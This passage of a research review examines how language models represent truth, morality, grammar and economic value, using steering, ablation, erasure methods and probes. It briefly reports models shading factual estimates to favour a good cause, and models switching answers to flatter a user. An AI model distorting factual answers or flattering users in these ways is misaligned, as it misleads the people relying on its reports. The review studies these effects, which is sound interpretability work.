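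The M and N answers and the ratings rule out letters as the explanation for the transfer to headlines, but the axis could follow the favorable answer much as these vectors followed a letter. On Social Chemistry 101, a dataset of moral judgments about everyday actions, however, the vectors followed meaning more than letters under all five reassignments. Those vectors came from middle layers, so depth rather than the kind of judgment may explain the difference.

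Tasks can share directions without having anything evaluative in common. In *DecodeShare*, Shao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for directions along which activations vary while models generate answers in every task they tested, including arithmetic and commonsense questions. Removing these directions damaged decisions far more than removing the same number of other directions with similar activity. Commonly used steering vectors overlapped with the shared directions, so a vector might transfer between tasks simply because it affects something they all use.

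Steering also can't show that the model normally judges headlines along the Judgment Axis, because, as Venkatesh and Kurapath argue, other directions could have the same effect. They found that adding a random perpendicular vector of length 1 to a steering vector changed its effect negligibly, by an average of 0.12 to 0.13 standard deviations. But if the steering vectors were much longer than 1, the addition would barely have changed their direction.

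### The prediction about arithmetic

Lu and colleagues regard the axis as a signal for assent, so they expect steering to have little effect on a question such as "3 + 8 = ?", which doesn't call for a stance. If steering did change the answer, the axis would look more like a source of general disturbance, or like the shared directions in *DecodeShare*.

They predict this but report no test of it. Their arithmetic task asked whether given sums were right or wrong, which does call for a stance, and they used it only to compare axes. A fair test would need numerical questions that are about as hard for the model as the judgments. If the model is almost certain that an answer is 11, moderate steering may not change it, so an unchanged answer wouldn't show that the axis is unrelated to arithmetic.

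Even if the prediction is correct, the axis could still be a yes signal or a shared output stage for verdicts, since neither would help the model choose between 11 and 12. Lu and colleagues might accept that the axis is a shared output stage, because they describe different judgments as converging on a common core. But their account would then be compatible with separate modules for evaluating truth and value.

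Several controls would make the transfer between domains much stronger evidence against modules:

| Control | Explanation it would test |
|---|---|
| Random directions from the top principal components, with strengths chosen by the same rule and matched for their effect on unrelated text | Any direction of high variance moves judgments |
| Opposite questions, such as whether a headline is negative | Steering only makes the favorable answer more likely |
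| Steering only the tokens of a statement that comes before the instructions | Steering acts on the answer and not on the evaluation |
| Stopping the steering before the final answer | Steering changes the verdict without changing the reasoning |
| Numerical questions of similar difficulty | Steering disturbs every kind of answer |
| Steering with the Valence Axis and the Objective Truth Axis as well | Transfer works only from opinions to other judgments |

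One could extend the last control by splitting the Objective Truth Axis into a part along the Judgment Axis and a part perpendicular to it. If steering with the perpendicular part changed answers about the alphabet but not those about opinions or headlines, the model would have a direction specific to the alphabet task, however well the Judgment Axis transferred. If it changed none of the answers, even at strengths with a similar effect on unrelated text, the difference between the two axes would probably be noise or irrelevant to the answers.

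## Crossing kinds of value and ablating one

Different kinds of value often go together. For example, a ransom note full of grammatical mistakes is bad both morally and grammatically. If a model rates it low on both counts, it might be using one scale for everything, or two separate scales that give similar ratings here. To find out which, researchers need texts in which the two kinds of value vary independently, including grammatical descriptions of bad deeds and ungrammatical descriptions of good ones.

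Suppose a model's grammar rating is a × grammar + b × morality. If grammar and morality rise and fall together across the texts, many combinations of a and b fit the ratings equally well. If the two are uncorrelated, the ratings should correlate with morality only when b is not zero.

*Rule vs. Consequence* (2026) crosses the style of moral reasoning in a text with whether the judgment is positive or negative. In three models, including Qwen2.5-7B, it found one direction for each property, and the two were cleanly separated. Scores on each direction correlated above 0.85 with its own property and below 0.06 with the other.

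### What a dissociation shows

Neuropsychologists use a similar logic when they study brain damage. In a one-way dissociation, damage impairs one ability and spares another. People with prosopagnosia, for example, have trouble recognizing faces but may still recognize tools. This could happen even if one mechanism handles both, because faces may be harder to recognize, so that mild damage affects them first.

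In a two-way dissociation, a second patient has the opposite problem and recognizes faces but not tools. One task being harder than the other can't explain both patients, so separate mechanisms are the natural explanation.

They aren't the only possible explanation. *Double Dissociation and Isolable Cognitive Processes* (Chater and Ganis, 1991) gives the example of blisters on the hands. People use the same hands to throw a javelin and climb a rope, but a blister in one place can stop them from throwing and not from climbing, while a blister in a slightly different place does the reverse.

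Artificial networks can behave in the same way. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) cites work from 1993 in which David Plaut and Tim Shallice produced opposite deficits in a small network with no separate modules. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) disables attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, to find damage that makes language models answer like people with Broca's or Wernicke's aphasia. Even without the heads that tied in both rankings, the two types of damage had 383 heads in common, compared with 156 expected by chance.

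A dissociation shows that two abilities don't depend on exactly the same things, but they may still share a lot. If ablating a moral direction harms moral ratings but not grammar ratings, then grammar ratings don't need that direction. Testing whether moral ratings need a grammar direction requires ablating the grammar direction too.

### Good deeds in bad sentences

Cho and colleagues crossed moral value with two other kinds of value. They began with 17 actions, from donating a kidney to attacking a crowded venue, and wrote four versions of each with an increasing number of grammatical errors. About 41 people rated each of the 68 sentences for morality, and a separate group rated them for grammar, both on a scale from −10 to 10. These are four of the sentences with their average ratings:

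| Sentence | Morality | Grammar |
|---|---|---|
| "I donated my kidney to save a stranger's life." | 9.05 | 8.88 |
| "I donating me kidney four save stranger lifes." | 8.66 | −7.00 |
| "I sold counterfeit cancer medication to desperate patients." | −8.14 | 8.21 |
| "I selling counterfeit cancer medications desperate patient." | −8.38 | −5.44 |

The correlation between people's moral and grammar ratings was only 0.05, so people kept the two apart.

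A second set of 68 sentences combined the same actions with background objects at four price levels. For example, the kidney donor notices a nurse's watch, which is a $25 Casio, a Seiko, an Omega or a Patek Philippe costing tens of thousands of dollars. The models rated the object's economic value from −10, for something worth almost nothing, to 10, for something worth a million dollars or more. Cho and colleagues compared these ratings with retail prices, not human estimates, so the study doesn't show that people would ignore the moral context when guessing a price.

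Moral and grammar ratings had a correlation of 0.46 in Qwen2.5-7B and 0.40 in Gemma 3 27B. Qwen gave a grammar rating of −3.77 to a grammatically flawless sentence about abandoning one's children at a rest stop, and 9.29 to a sentence about using "my retirement saving" to fund clean water, which contains an error. People rated the grammar of the first sentence 8.22 and the second 4.95.

The effect on economic ratings was often larger. Economic ratings had a correlation with moral ratings of 0.73 in Qwen2.5-7B and 0.46 in GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model. The table compares some of the affected models with others that showed little effect. The grammar columns use people's ratings as the standard, and the price column uses the logarithm of the retail price.

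| Model | Grammar ratings with morality | Grammar ratings with grammar | Economic ratings with morality | Economic ratings with price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.45 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.30 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 0.39 | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.15 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.14 | 0.81 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 0.09 | 0.96 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.07 | 0.96 | 0.03 | 0.95 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.06 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.94 |
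| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.09 | 0.96 | −0.01 | 0.96 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.09 | 0.96 | 0.05 | 0.89 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.08 | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.87 |

Morality and price are uncorrelated in these sentences, so squaring each one's correlation with the ratings gives the share of variance it accounts for. In Qwen2.5-7B, morality accounts for 53% (0.73²) of the variance in economic ratings, and price for only 9%.

Morality affects grammar ratings but hardly affects economic ratings in Gemma 3 27B, while in GPT-5.4 nano it affects economic ratings but hardly affects grammar ratings. So models differ in which kinds of value they confuse, not just in how much they confuse them overall.

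The influence also runs mostly in one direction, from morality to the other kinds of value. Qwen2.5-7B's moral ratings had a correlation of 0.97 with people's moral ratings, but only 0.06 with grammar and 0.00 with price. One possible reason is that the model has much better information about the morality of these acts than about prices, and uses morality when other information is lacking. But inaccuracy about prices isn't enough to produce the effect. GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 were also inaccurate about prices, with correlations of 0.48 and 0.41, and morality had almost no influence on their economic ratings.

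Moral ratings may also look stable because most of the acts are extreme. *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026) finds that moral judgments can shift in other settings. Inducing positive emotions made seven models judge acts more acceptable, and inducing negative emotions made them judge acts less acceptable. This reversed up to 20% of yes-or-no moral judgments, and less capable models were more susceptible. People showed no systematic shift of this kind.

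Moral considerations can still affect a model's factual judgments, even though the correlation on these 68 sentences is low. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user would donate to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold and to a bad cause otherwise. Most models gave different estimates depending on which side helped the good cause. In one case, where the good cause needed an estimate below 40 million, Claude Opus 4.6 started at 54 million and revised its assumptions until it reached 36 million. Moral value affects the factual answer differently here, because the model is reasoning about the answer's consequences.

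### Pleasantness, rarity and brand names

Virtuous acts are also more pleasant to read about than cruel ones, so the models might be responding to sentiment. To test this, Cho and colleagues wrote morally neutral scenes that ranged from sinking into a hot bath to finding a decomposing rat, and combined them with the same kinds of errors and objects. Pleasantness had little effect on grammar ratings. Across the 11 models whose grammar ratings had followed morality, those ratings had an average correlation of 0.18 with pleasantness and 0.37 with morality.

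The economic results were less clear. Pleasantness correlated significantly with economic ratings in 8 of 19 models. In Qwen2.5-7B, that correlation was 0.85, higher than the 0.73 for morality. A general sense of good and bad could therefore explain much of the effect on prices in this model.

Cho and colleagues then tried to separate morality from pleasantness by adding unpleasant details to good acts and pleasant details to bad ones. Claude Opus 4.8 rated the new sentences, and its ratings of morality and pleasantness still correlated at 0.57 in the grammar set and 0.67 in the price set. After the researchers adjusted for pleasantness, Qwen2.5-7B's moral ratings correlated at 0.30 with its grammar ratings and 0.46 with its economic ratings. Morality therefore had an influence of its own, although they ran this test on only one model.

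The new sentences may also fix a weakness in the original price set, which paired different actions with different types of objects. For example, the kidney donor sees a watch, while the seller of fake medicine stands next to a wall clock. If a model overprices watches and underprices clocks, its economic ratings will appear to follow morality. The published examples of the pleasantness test have the same problem, with watches in a pleasant scene and clocks in an unpleasant one. In the published example from the new set, the same four watches appear in both the good and the bad version.

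Rarity is another possible explanation, since both crimes and grammatical errors may be uncommon in the training text. Cho and colleagues measured how unexpected each sentence was to Qwen2.5-7B. This measure was strongly related to the grammar ratings (−0.59) but only weakly to the moral ones (−0.15). After they adjusted for it, the correlation between moral and grammar ratings was still 0.49.

The last of these controls concerned brand names. The researchers had built their direction for economic value from expensive and cheap items, some of them branded, so it might have represented fame instead of price. They rebuilt it with generic descriptions, such as "famous painting" instead of "Banksy painting". In Qwen2.5-7B, the highest correlation between moral and economic projections rose from 0.43 to 0.78, so brand names in the items used to build the direction can't explain the overlap. The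 test sentences still contained brand names.

The wording of the question mattered more. When the prompt defined economic value as the market price "independent of any moral or emotional connotations", only 5 of the 19 affected models still showed a significant effect. When the models were asked to reason step by step, 4 of the 19 still showed one, and none of the 11 models affected on grammar did. Part of the confusion may therefore come from how a model interprets a quick request to rate "value", rather than from an inability to distinguish economic value from moral value.

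### Moral and economic projections in the activations

Cho and colleagues extracted a difference-of-means direction for each kind of value, using 48 virtuous and 48 harmful actions for the moral direction. They then projected the test sentences onto these directions at every layer.

In Qwen2.5-7B, the correlation between moral and grammar projections peaked at 0.75 at layer 21. At that layer, the projections showed the same asymmetry as the ratings. A sentence's morality affected its projection onto the grammar direction, but its grammar had no significant effect on its projection onto the moral direction. The projections also overlapped in base models.

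As with the Judgment Axis, such correlations don't show that two directions are close together. But if the grammar direction tilted even slightly toward morality, moral content would have a real influence on anything that reads that direction.

The results for price are harder to reconcile with one shared axis. In early layers, moral and economic projections had positive correlations, including 0.37 in Qwen2.5-7B. But in the middle layers the correlations became strongly negative:

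| Model | Layer | Correlation between moral and economic projections |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17 | −0.80 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 23 | −0.47 |
| Mistral-Small 24B | 20 | −0.56 |

At layer 17 of Qwen2.5-7B, sentences about virtuous acts lie toward the cheap end of the economic direction, although the model later gives the objects in those sentences higher economic ratings. If a model placed virtuous acts and expensive objects at the same end of one fixed axis, the correlation between virtue and position along the economic direction should stay positive.

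The negative correlations could reflect the examples used to build the economic direction. The expensive ones included a superyacht and a private island, so the direction may partly represent luxury, which perhaps fits greed better than it fits donating a kidney. Whatever the cause, the correlation's sign at one layer doesn't predict whether morality will raise or lower the final rating.

### Erasing a direction and reflecting it

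To test whether moral content in the activations affects the other ratings, Cho and colleagues used directional ablation. Let x be an activation and v the moral direction, scaled to length 1. Ordinary ablation is then

x′ = x − (x·v)v

Cho and colleagues relied on a "double" version, which subtracts the part along v twice:

x′ = x − 2(x·v)v

For the cheerful headline in the earlier example, double ablation gives (−0.4, −2.2, −1), and the projection changes from 2.0 to −2.0 rather than to zero. This reflects the activation without erasing anything, so applying it again would restore the original exactly.

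Reflection can also shift the average. If the sentences' moral projections range from 8 to 12, reflection moves them to between −12 and −8, which reverses their order but also pushes every activation far from its usual position. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* treats this kind of damage as a stress test because it may put a model in a state that never occurs in ordinary use.

The researchers applied the reflection to every token at one layer at a time. In the middle layers of Qwen2.5-7B, the reflection lowered the correlation between the model's moral ratings and people's from 0.92 to 0.68. But grammar ratings became more accurate, and the correlation between economic ratings and actual prices rose from 0.20 to 0.55 at the best layer. Gemma-2 9B and Mistral-Small 24B showed the same pattern.

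Reflecting the grammar direction made grammar ratings less accurate. Reflecting the grammar or economic direction affected moral ratings less than reflecting the moral direction affected grammar and economic ratings. This comes close to a two-way dissociation between morality and grammar. Reflecting the economic direction didn't change economic ratings, perhaps because they were already so inaccurate. None of the three interventions affected ratings of animals' size, states' temperature or how wet types of weather are.

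Single ablation didn't reliably affect even the moral ratings. Cho and colleagues suggest that the model may represent morality redundantly, and a rough calculation supports this. Suppose a moral rating is a signal of strength 1 plus noise, and a share f of the signal runs along v. Erasing v leaves 1 − f of the signal, and reflecting it leaves 1 − 2f. If reflection lowers the correlation from 0.92 to 0.68, f is about 0.3. Erasing v would then lower the correlation only to about 0.85, which would be easy to miss. On this estimate, about 70% of the moral signal reaches the rating some other way.

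Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, got a much larger effect from true erasure. They used film reviews that Pythia-2.8B, an older research model, had classified correctly, and removed a sentiment direction from every token at every layer. Accuracy fell from 100% to 62%, which is 76% of the distance to chance. Removing random directions changed it by less than 1%. They had searched for the direction with the strongest effect on the output, and removing it at every layer prevented later layers from restoring it. Doing the same with the moral direction would be a stricter test than reflecting it at one layer.

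### Why reflection might improve a rating

Reflecting one direction changes projections onto any other direction that isn't perpendicular to it. If g is the grammar direction, the new projection is

x′·g = x·g − 2(x·v)(v·g)

The change is proportional to v·g, the cosine between the two directions. *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (2025) reports that shifting tokens along one direction of meaning also shifts them along others, in proportion to the cosine between the directions.

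This geometry alone wouldn't make the ratings more accurate, though. If moral content affected the grammar rating only through the overlap between v and g, reflection would replace a bonus for virtue with an equal bonus for vice.

An example with economic ratings shows what else must happen. Suppose price has a weight of 1 in the rating and morality has a weight of 3, and the two are uncorrelated with equal variance. The rating's correlation with price is then 1/√(1² + 3²), or 0.32. What an intervention does depends on how much of the moral influence runs along v:

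| Share of the moral influence along v | No intervention | Erasing v | Reflecting v |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.32 | 1.00 | 0.32 |
| Half | 0.32 | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| None | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.32 |

When half of the moral influence on a rating runs along v, reflection reverses that half, so the two halves cancel. Moral information may therefore still be present in two places, with opposite effects on the rating, even if the ratings improve after reflection. Cho and colleagues measured how closely the ratings matched the truth after the intervention. Also measuring the ratings' remaining correlation with morality would show whether the moral influence had vanished, shrunk or changed sign.

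Even perfect cancellation would not fully explain the result for prices. If moral content simply adds to the economic rating, removing its whole contribution would raise the correlation with price from 0.20 to 0.20/√(1 − 0.73²), or about 0.29, but the observed value was 0.55. Some of the difference may come from choosing the best layer, or from other features of the scenes that affected the ratings. The moral content may also have made the ratings depend less on the object the model was supposed to price. That would fit the finding that a clearer definition of economic value removed the effect in most models.

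### Interference without a common axis

Changing the moral representation in these models also changes other judgments, and moral content affects grammar and economic ratings even without any intervention. The modular account predicts that changing the moral representation would leave other judgments unchanged, so these results are evidence against fully separate modules, at least in the models that show the effect. The models could still have a weaker kind of modularity, with specialized mechanisms that can interfere with one another.

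The shared-axis account also conflicts with the results, because reflecting the moral direction improved the grammar and price ratings. If the model judged grammar and price only along that direction, reflecting it should have damaged those ratings too. The model must therefore have information about grammar and price outside that direction.

A defender of the shared axis could reply that the moral direction isn't the Judgment Axis. Cho and colleagues built the moral direction from descriptions of actions, without asking the model for a verdict, so a common axis might appear only when the model prepares its answer. Liga and colleagues found something like this. They subtracted the average activation for unacceptable versions of a sentence from the average for acceptable ones, both taken at the final token of the prompt. Adding this direction moved moral, other normative and descriptive judgments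 the same way in all 14 models. One could test the reply directly by ablating the Judgment Axis in Qwen2.5-7B while the model rates grammar and price. If both ratings became less accurate and unrelated ratings did not, that would be good evidence for a shared axis.

The results might have a simpler explanation. A high number was the favorable answer for all three kinds of value, so moral content might push a model toward high numbers in general. The ratings of animals don't rule this out, because those prompts contained no moral content. A better test would be to ask how cheap the nurse's watch is. Ratings of cheapness should fall if the kidney donation makes the watch seem more valuable, but rise if the donation only makes high numbers more likely.

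## Looking for directions specific to one domain

A probe's success or failure outside its own domain can't settle whether a model has general directions, domain-specific ones or both.

Suppose the average activation for true statements minus the average for false ones is (1, 2) in one domain and (1, −2) in another. If the activations otherwise vary equally in every direction, the best probe for the first domain has weights (1, 2). In the second domain, this probe scores true statements 3 lower than false ones on average, since 1 × 1 + 2 × (−2) = −3, so it classifies them backwards. But a probe with weights (1, 0) gives true statements a higher average score in both domains. The first probe fails to transfer because it relies mostly on the second entry, even though the domains share a direction.

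Successful transfer doesn't rule out domain-specific directions either. If the activations for true and false statements differ by (2, 1, 0) in one domain and (2, 0, 1) in another, a probe trained in either domain works in the other because both differences are large in the first entry. But the first domain also differs in the second entry, and the second domain in the third, so truth could still be read from those entries if the first were ablated.

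### Negation, difficulty and instructions

The early-layer probes that classified negated statements backwards are a real case of this. Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann reported similar failures in 2024. In the same year, Lennart Bürger, Fred Hamprecht and Boaz Nadler explained these failures with two directions. True statements score higher than false ones along a general direction, with or without a "not". A polarity direction gives the same order for statements without a "not" but reverses it for statements with one. A probe trained only on statements without a "not" can rely on either direction.

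*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi) measures the general and polarity directions at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. At layer 7, the polarity direction accounts for about 38% of the variance related to truth, and the general direction for about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had analyzed, each accounts for about 33%. The general direction dominates from the middle layers onward. The two-dimensional picture therefore seems to describe a stage of processing, and someone who studied a single layer could misjudge how general the model's truth direction is.

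Difficulty also affects how well a probe works. Poulis and colleagues trained a probe on statements like "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille." Its AUROC was only 0.57 on similar statements about five cities. A probe trained on the five-city statements reached 0.82, so the activations did contain the answer, but the two-city probe missed it. The model can judge two cities by checking two facts, but it has to count to judge five. On harder problems, the activations may contain little for a probe to find. A probe trained on prompts about whether sums with three operations were correct scored just 0.59 on new sums of the same kind, perhaps because the model had not worked out the answers.

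The most relevant result for Lu and colleagues' axis is about instructions. Poulis and colleagues presented the same statements either alone or after the question "Is the following correct?" For simple facts about cities, the probes from the two versions were nearly perpendicular. Probes from differently worded instructions, though, were very similar to one another. Instructions also improved transfer between some domains. A probe trained on sums with two operations transferred weakly to city facts without an instruction, but had an average AUROC of 0.96 with one.

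All of Lu and colleagues' tasks require a verdict, so their axes may agree partly because of this shared requirement. That would be consistent with their axis being a late decision variable.

### Erasing a property from the activations

Instead of relying on transfer, researchers can remove a direction and check what the activations still contain. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which repeats three steps:

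1. Train a linear probe to predict the property.
2. Remove the part of every activation that lies along the probe's weights.
3. Train a new probe on what remains, and stop when no probe does better than always guessing the most common label.

Each new probe is perpendicular to the earlier ones, because the activations no longer vary along those directions. Ravfogel and colleagues tested the method on word embeddings, using words with a strong male or female association. A linear classifier distinguished the two groups perfectly at first, but was right only 49.3% of the time after 35 rounds. A small neural network was still right 85.0% of the time, so the method removes only the information that a linear probe can use.

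INLP can need more rounds than there are separate signals, as the earlier example of stance and noise shows. The activation there is (s + n, n), where s is stance and n is noise, and the ideal probe has weights (1, −1). Removing that direction leaves (n + s/2, n + s/2), so a second probe can still read the stance, though less accurately, and INLP needs a second round to erase it. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) reports a similar result for word embeddings, where one projection along the difference of means hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP.

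A newer method, least-squares concept erasure, is usually known by the title of the paper that introduced it, *LEACE* (2023). The paper proves that linear probes can do no better than a constant guess exactly when the average activation is the same for every label. LEACE makes the averages equal while changing the activations as little as possible. It rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions, finds the part that correlates with the label, reverses the rescaling for that part, and subtracts it from the original activation:

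r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

Here μ is the average activation, W does the rescaling, P picks out the part that correlates with the label, and W⁺ reverses the rescaling. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that P covers at most one direction when the label has two values, such as true and false.

In the example, LEACE subtracts exactly the stance and leaves everything else:

| Method | What remains of (s + n, n) | Can a linear probe still read the stance? |
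|---|---|---|
| INLP, one round | (n + s/2, n + s/2) | Yes, less accurately |
| INLP, two rounds | (0, 0) | No |
| Projecting out the difference of means | (0, n) | No |
| LEACE | (n, n) | No |

INLP took out 360 dimensions over 20 rounds to remove part-of-speech information from BERT's activations and still left some behind, while LEACE took out 17. A crude method can also make a model seem more dependent on a property than it is. When LEACE removed part-of-speech information from every layer of Meta's LLaMA 7B, the model's prediction error rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, compared with 3.24 for an older method that ignores correlations between features. Removing random directions had no visible effect.

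### General and specific directions for truth

Ying and colleagues used both tools to test their spectrum hypothesis. They had about 1,200 statements for each of four types of truth and 4,000 short items for the fifth, ethical truth. In each of these items, the user describes an action and the model replies "This is wrong" or "This is not wrong." Either reply can be correct, depending on the action, so a probe for correct replies has to track whether the verdict fits the action, not just how good the action is.

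In Llama-3.3-70B, a probe trained on any one of the five types worked well on the others. The direction for ethical truth is therefore at least partly aligned with the directions for truth about geometry and fiction, which partly supports the shared-axis account.

The probes for ordinary truth failed on two kinds of lies, with an AUROC of about 0.55 on both. For sycophantic lies, the model first answered a multiple-choice science question without context. It then saw the question again from a user with an impressive made-up biography, who suggested an answer. If the model switched to the user's answer, the reply counted as a lie. In the honest control, the same user suggested the model's original answer. For what Ying and colleagues call expectation-inverted lies, the model was prompted to pretend to be a dishonest person, so true statements counted as lies. A probe trained on these lies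 had an AUROC of about 0.28 on ordinary statements, so it mostly ranked true and false ones backwards. This would make sense if the probe had partly learned literal truth, because its training data labeled true statements as lies.

Ying and colleagues take the success of the probe trained on all the domains together as evidence that the model already had a general direction. This is weak evidence against the modular account, because a joint probe might succeed without any shared representation. If one domain uses the direction (1, 0) and another uses (0, 1), a probe with the weights (1, 1) works in both. Ying and colleagues acknowledge this possibility in their discussion, where they suggest that general directions may be sums of specific ones.

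To look for narrower directions, the researchers used a two-stage version of INLP. They first trained probes on all domains together, projecting out each direction in turn, and then did the same for smaller groups of domains. After removing these directions, they trained new probes on one domain at a time. These probes were still accurate in their own domain, but most did little better than chance elsewhere. The paper is inconsistent about how many directions they removed before training the final probes. Its text gives 14, but its figure captions give 21 or 22.

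The first stage produced five perpendicular directions that were accurate across all the domains. The first direction's accuracy ranged from 0.85 on logical statements to 1.00 on a test in which the model lies about insider trading. This counts against the simplest version of the shared-axis account, because truth remained readable in every domain after the best general direction was removed. But the five directions may not be five separate signals. The squared cosines between one vector and a set of perpendicular directions add up to at most 1, so all five could have a cosine of up to 0.45 with the same underlying direction, and all five could be accurate if there is little noise along them.

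The LEACE experiment is more decisive evidence that the directions can't all be identical. When Ying and colleagues erased one type of truth by making the averages for true and false statements equal, probes for that type fell to chance, but new probes for the other domains remained almost perfect on their own data. If true and false statements differed along exactly the same direction in every domain, making the averages equal in one domain would have made them equal in all, and every probe would have fallen to chance.

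The directions might still be quite close, since erasing one direction leaves part of any other that isn't parallel to it. With an ordinary projection, a difference vector 20 degrees from the erased direction would keep about a third of its length, which may be enough for accurate classification. The pattern of transfer after the erasure is more informative. Probes still worked in some of the other domains but failed in others, and which ones failed depended on the type of truth that was missing. This suggests that there are directions of intermediate generality, shared by only some domains.

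Ying and colleagues also fitted a model that assigned a number of dimensions to every possible group of domains. It assigned the most to groups of three to six domains, and fewer to single domains or to the group of all domains. The method was biased against finding directions specific to one domain, because the fit penalized each added dimension and such a direction explains very little of the data relative to that penalty.

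### Steering with general and specific directions

If the domain-specific directions affect the model's behavior, steering along them should change its answers. Ying and colleagues tested this in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with 1,024 factual questions, each paired with its correct answer and a wrong answer of the same kind, such as another person's name. Steering along the domain-specific directions widened the gap between the two answers' log-probabilities by 0.05 on average, while steering along the general direction narrowed it by 0.07.

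These effects are small. The helpful directions raised the odds of the correct answer relative to the wrong one by about 5%, mainly by making the wrong answer less likely. The general direction lowered those odds by about 7%, because it made both answers more likely but increased the wrong one more. When the model was already very confident in the correct answer, the changes grew to about +0.10 and −0.11.

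Ying and colleagues point out that the test favored directions from factual datasets, because all the questions were about facts, while the general direction also had to cover sycophancy. The direction specific to sycophancy did even more harm than the general one. So the experiment shows only that directions from factual domains suit factual questions, not that specific directions are better in general. It also lacks a comparison with random directions, which matters for effects this small.

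These results may be compatible with Lu and colleagues' steering, where a single axis moved judgments in several domains, because the tasks differed. Their model had to accept or reject something already in the prompt, whereas here the model had to favor one name over another. A general direction could control whether the model agrees that a statement is true but not help it recall who won a prize. Running both tasks with the same directions would show whether the difference in tasks explains the results.

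### Directions for kinds of moral concern

The best evidence for specific directions within morality comes from Moral Foundations Theory, the theory that people base moral judgments on several distinct concerns, or foundations: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity, with liberty sometimes added as a sixth. According to a rival theory, moral judgments are based mostly on perceived harm.

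Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, looked for the first five foundations in 14 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They used about 200 one-sentence scenarios for each foundation, and a similar number about breaches of ordinary social norms. To find a direction for each foundation, they subtracted the average activation for a comparison group from the average for that foundation's scenarios. They then projected Reddit posts that people had labeled with a single foundation onto these directions.

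In the seven base models, every foundation's posts scored higher than posts about social norms. The gaps ranged from 0.16 to 0.71 times the typical spread within a group. They were largest for authority, with a median AUROC of 0.611, and smallest for loyalty, with 0.562. The directions carry over from invented scenarios to real posts, a demanding test, but they separate the posts poorly. These figures somewhat overstate the separation because they come from the best layer for each foundation, chosen only from layers where the gap had the expected sign.

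The comparison between foundations gives less support to the idea of five separate concerns. In all 14 models, posts about loyalty and posts about authority were hard to tell apart, with gaps of 0.06 to 0.27. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, these gaps correspond to AUROCs of about 0.52 to 0.58. Sanctity was distinct from the other foundations in 12 models. Fairness was closer to authority than to care in 12 models, although the theory groups it with care. Yu and colleagues describe roughly three clusters: care, sanctity, and a combination of the other three.

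Yu and colleagues also steered each model along each direction while it filled in a questionnaire about the foundations. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation, ratings on the target foundation's items rose almost linearly with steering strength. They chose the layer with the best response in each case, which makes a high success rate more likely. Higher ratings could also come from a general tendency to agree, so it matters whether steering toward care, for example, raises ratings on the care items more than on the loyalty items.

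Some moral directions may be narrower than a foundation. Yu and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite an activation as a combination of a few directions from a large learned set. Among the learned directions close to care in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, some responded to descriptions of physical suffering and others to emotional distress. In 17 of 20 cases across four models, steering with the ten learned directions closest to a foundation had a stronger effect than steering with the foundation's own direction.

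Reblitz-Richardson trained a probe for each of the six foundations in OLMo-2 1B, comparing each moral sentence with a neutral one of similar length, structure and topic. The average cosine between the six directions was 0.26 at layer 7, and every pair had a positive cosine. For the six non-moral concepts with matched neutral sentences, the average was 0.013, so the moral directions share something that the non-moral ones don't. If each foundation's direction combines one common part with a perpendicular part of its own, a cosine of 0.26 means the common part makes up 26% of its squared length. The remaining 74% would be specific to the foundation or noise.

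Noise is a serious concern because each probe had 2,048 weights and only 32 pairs of training sentences. Test accuracy was close to perfect, but each foundation had only 16 test sentences, so even a perfect score is compatible with a true accuracy of 79%. Reblitz-Richardson also extracted directions from an independent set of scenarios in OLMo-2 7B. Directions for the same foundation from the two datasets had cosines of just 0.07 to 0.21, while directions for different foundations from the same dataset averaged about 0.4 or higher. The independent set had only five scenarios per foundation, and all the foundations shared one set of neutral sentences, which raises the cosines within a dataset. Even so, the directions depended more on the dataset than on the foundation.

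The six directions span five dimensions at every layer, but this adds very little evidence that the foundations are separate. Reblitz-Richardson subtracts the directions' average before counting, so five is the maximum, and six random directions would reach it too. The count rules out a collapse into one moral direction but can't distinguish integrated foundations from isolated ones.

We also don't know whether the common part is moral. Sentences about cruelty or betrayal are more emotional than their neutral counterparts, so the six directions might share a response to emotion. Of the six control concepts, only sentiment is clearly emotional, so the controls couldn't reveal an emotional component shared by several concepts. Reblitz-Richardson identifies the missing control as a set of emotional but non-moral concepts with their own matched neutral sentences.

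### How the contrast shapes the answer

Whether moral directions look shared or separate can depend on the comparison group. Suppose the average activation for each of five moral foundations is m + g + sᵢ, where m is the average for neutral sentences, g is common to all moral sentences, and sᵢ is specific to foundation i. Let g and all the sᵢ have length 1 and be perpendicular to each other.

Subtracting the neutral average gives g + sᵢ. Any two of these directions have a cosine of 0.5, because g contributes half of each one's squared length. If we instead subtract the average of the other four foundations, g cancels out, leaving sᵢ minus the average of the other specific parts. Any two of these directions have a cosine of −0.25. The choice of which average to subtract therefore determines whether the foundations appear to share a moral component or to oppose each other.

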